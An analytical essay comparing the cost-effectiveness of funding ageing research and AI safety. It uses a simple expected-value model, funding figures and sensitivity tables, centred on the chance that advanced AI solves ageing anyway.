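The Division of Aging Biology, part of the National Institute on Aging, receives about 0.7% of the NIH budget. Total public funding for ageing biology is higher, since the cancer and heart institutes also fund work on how cells age, but the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives acknowledges that nobody has calculated the total. It also cites a finding that the best predictor of an NIH institute's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008, so habit may influence the budget more than forecasts do.

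The private figure comes from *Longevity biotech investment 2026* (2026), by the trade site Longevity.Technology, which used its own chatbot to analyse investment data. The report also gives $3.74 billion for the first quarter of 2026, about $1.5 billion of it from a single deal. Lifespan Research Institute's *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025) gives a higher total, $8.49 billion for 2024, but from nearly twice as many deals. The two sources seem to define the field differently, so comparing their totals doesn't show that investment fell.

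Ageing research therefore gets more money than AI safety if private investment is counted, and probably less if only grants and public research are. Companies pay for products they can sell, so they have little reason to test an off-patent drug like metformin or to find out whether a biomarker predicts longer life. Those projects can be neglected even though the field as a whole is fairly well funded.

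### What a year of progress is worth

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a donor could make ageing research go faster, so that a successful treatment arrived a year earlier. Then

value of the speed-up = *B* × *p* × (1 − *q*)

Here *B* is the number of deaths a year's head start would prevent, *p* is the chance that ageing research succeeds without advanced AI, and *q* is the chance that advanced AI would soon solve the problem anyway. The value used for *B* is 36.5 million, which assumes a treatment that ends all age-related deaths. The value used for *p* is 10%, which is only a guess.

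| Chance that AI would soon solve ageing (*q*) | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 million |
| 0.5 | 1.8 million |
| 0.8 | 0.7 million |

Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the value to a quarter, because 1 − *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Two people who agree on all the biology could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of four if they interpret the AI forecasts differently.

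Treating *q* as the chance that advanced AI arrives sets it too high, because AI also has to find a treatment, and the treatment has to reach patients before ordinary research would have produced one. Someone who gives AI a 60% chance of arriving in time, and a 50% chance of then curing ageing soon enough, should set *q* at 30%. If both chances are 90%, *q* is 81%.

Current ageing research and transformative AI could produce drugs within a few years of each other. A drug that starts mouse tests now could be ready around 2040 if everything goes well. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. A drug that AI designed that year would still need trials, and even if those took half the usual nine years, it would not be ready until about 2042 or 2043.

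The model leaves out two things that have opposite effects. The first is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, since a cure for ageing is worth nothing to the people who die in it. That chance should also be subtracted from the last factor. With *q* at 0.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

However, some ageing research would still be useful if AI did the rest. AlphaFold 2 depended on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and similar data on how people age would be useful to an AI biologist. Suppose half of a project's benefit survives even if AI finds the cure. The last factor is then (1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.2 and 0.6 when *q* is 0.8, so the project's value changes by a factor of 1.5 instead of four. Long human studies and tests of biomarkers are good candidates for such projects because they take years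 and AI can't easily speed them up. The US president's budget request for 2027 includes $25 million for biomarkers of ageing, according to the American Federation for Aging Research's news item *President’s FY2027 Budget request includes $25 million for NIA to support Biomarkers*.

### Which inputs drive the ranking

A donor comparing ageing research with other causes also needs to know the cost of speeding it up by a year. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's model of research, one extra year's worth of spending brings the solution forward by about a year. Public and private spending on ageing research totals roughly $6 billion a year. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 0.5, the cost per death prevented is about $3,300, somewhat lower than for mosquito nets. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

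| Input | Pessimistic value | Cost per death prevented | Optimistic value | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves it anyway (*q*) | 0.8 | $8,200 | 0.2 | $2,100 |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 1% | $33,000 | 30% | $1,100 |
| Cost of a one-year speed-up | $10 billion | $5,500 | $346 million | $190 |
| Deaths prevented per year (*B*) | 3.65 million | $33,000 | 36.5 million | $3,300 |

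Changing *q* alone is enough to move ageing research from better than nets to worse. But the chance of success and the cost of a speed-up each change the answer about 30-fold, and people who argue about AI timelines often say little about either. The $190 figure is certainly too low, because it treats progress as depending only on government biology and ignores the companies that run the trials. Counting deaths also leaves out how much life each person gains. A child saved from malaria may gain 60 years, while someone freed from ageing could gain centuries.

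We can do the same calculation for AI safety. If $1 billion lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would prevent 800,000 deaths on average among the 8 billion people alive, at $1,250 per death. If it lowered the chance by only 0.001 points, the cost would be $12,500 per death. The middle estimate for ageing lies between these two figures, and nobody can measure which AI safety figure is closer to the truth.

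Expecting AI earlier can also lower the value of ageing research while raising the value of AI safety work. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within 20 years rises from 25% to 75%, and such AI would have an 80% chance of solving ageing. Then *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which halves the value of ageing research. If today's safety work is useful only when AI arrives in that period, its value triples. The change in forecast alone therefore raises the value of AI safety work relative to ageing research sixfold.

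Predictability affects *q*, *p* and the date by which work has to start. It doesn't affect how many people die of old age or how little money a field receives, since both are facts about the present. *B* depends on what counts as success, but a donor can define success in advance and estimate *p* for that definition. For example, a treatment that prevents a tenth of age-related deaths is worth less than a cure but is much more likely.

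Being unsure about *q* also does not in itself make ageing research a worse choice, because the formula is linear in *q*. A donor who thinks 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely should get the same answer as one who is sure it is 0.5. A donor who counts future generations will rank AI safety much higher, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, but whether to count them is a moral judgement that no forecast can settle.

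### Two tempting rules

The foreseeable part of AI is how capable the models will become, and companies already pay for that because they expect to profit. A rule of funding what is foreseeable seems to favour AI because the loss of a language model follows a smooth curve, but that curve doesn't show whether safety research will work. Within ageing research, the same rule would favour testing more compounds on mice, where about a quarter have succeeded. That rate is useful for planning the next batch, but it doesn't show whether any of the compounds will help people.

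The rule "fund what is uncertain" doesn't settle the choice either, because the timing of major advances is very uncertain in both fields. Uncertainty is valuable mainly when a cheap early test can show a donor whether to stop funding a project, and ageing research has few such tests because its mouse studies are slow. Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive does strengthen the case for preparations that take a long time, such as training specialists, but it doesn't justify every AI safety project.

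Under both rules, donors may also mistake perceived predictability for measured predictability. Someone who takes a vivid scenario of AI in 2027 as settled might put *q* at 0.9 when a calibrated forecaster would say 0.5, and would then undervalue ageing research fivefold. AI researchers have revised their own dates so much that few people can justify that much confidence. Someone who believes the dates given by longevity advocates might put *p* at 50% when 10% would be generous, and would then overvalue ageing research fivefold. If a donor made both mistakes, the two errors would cancel out.
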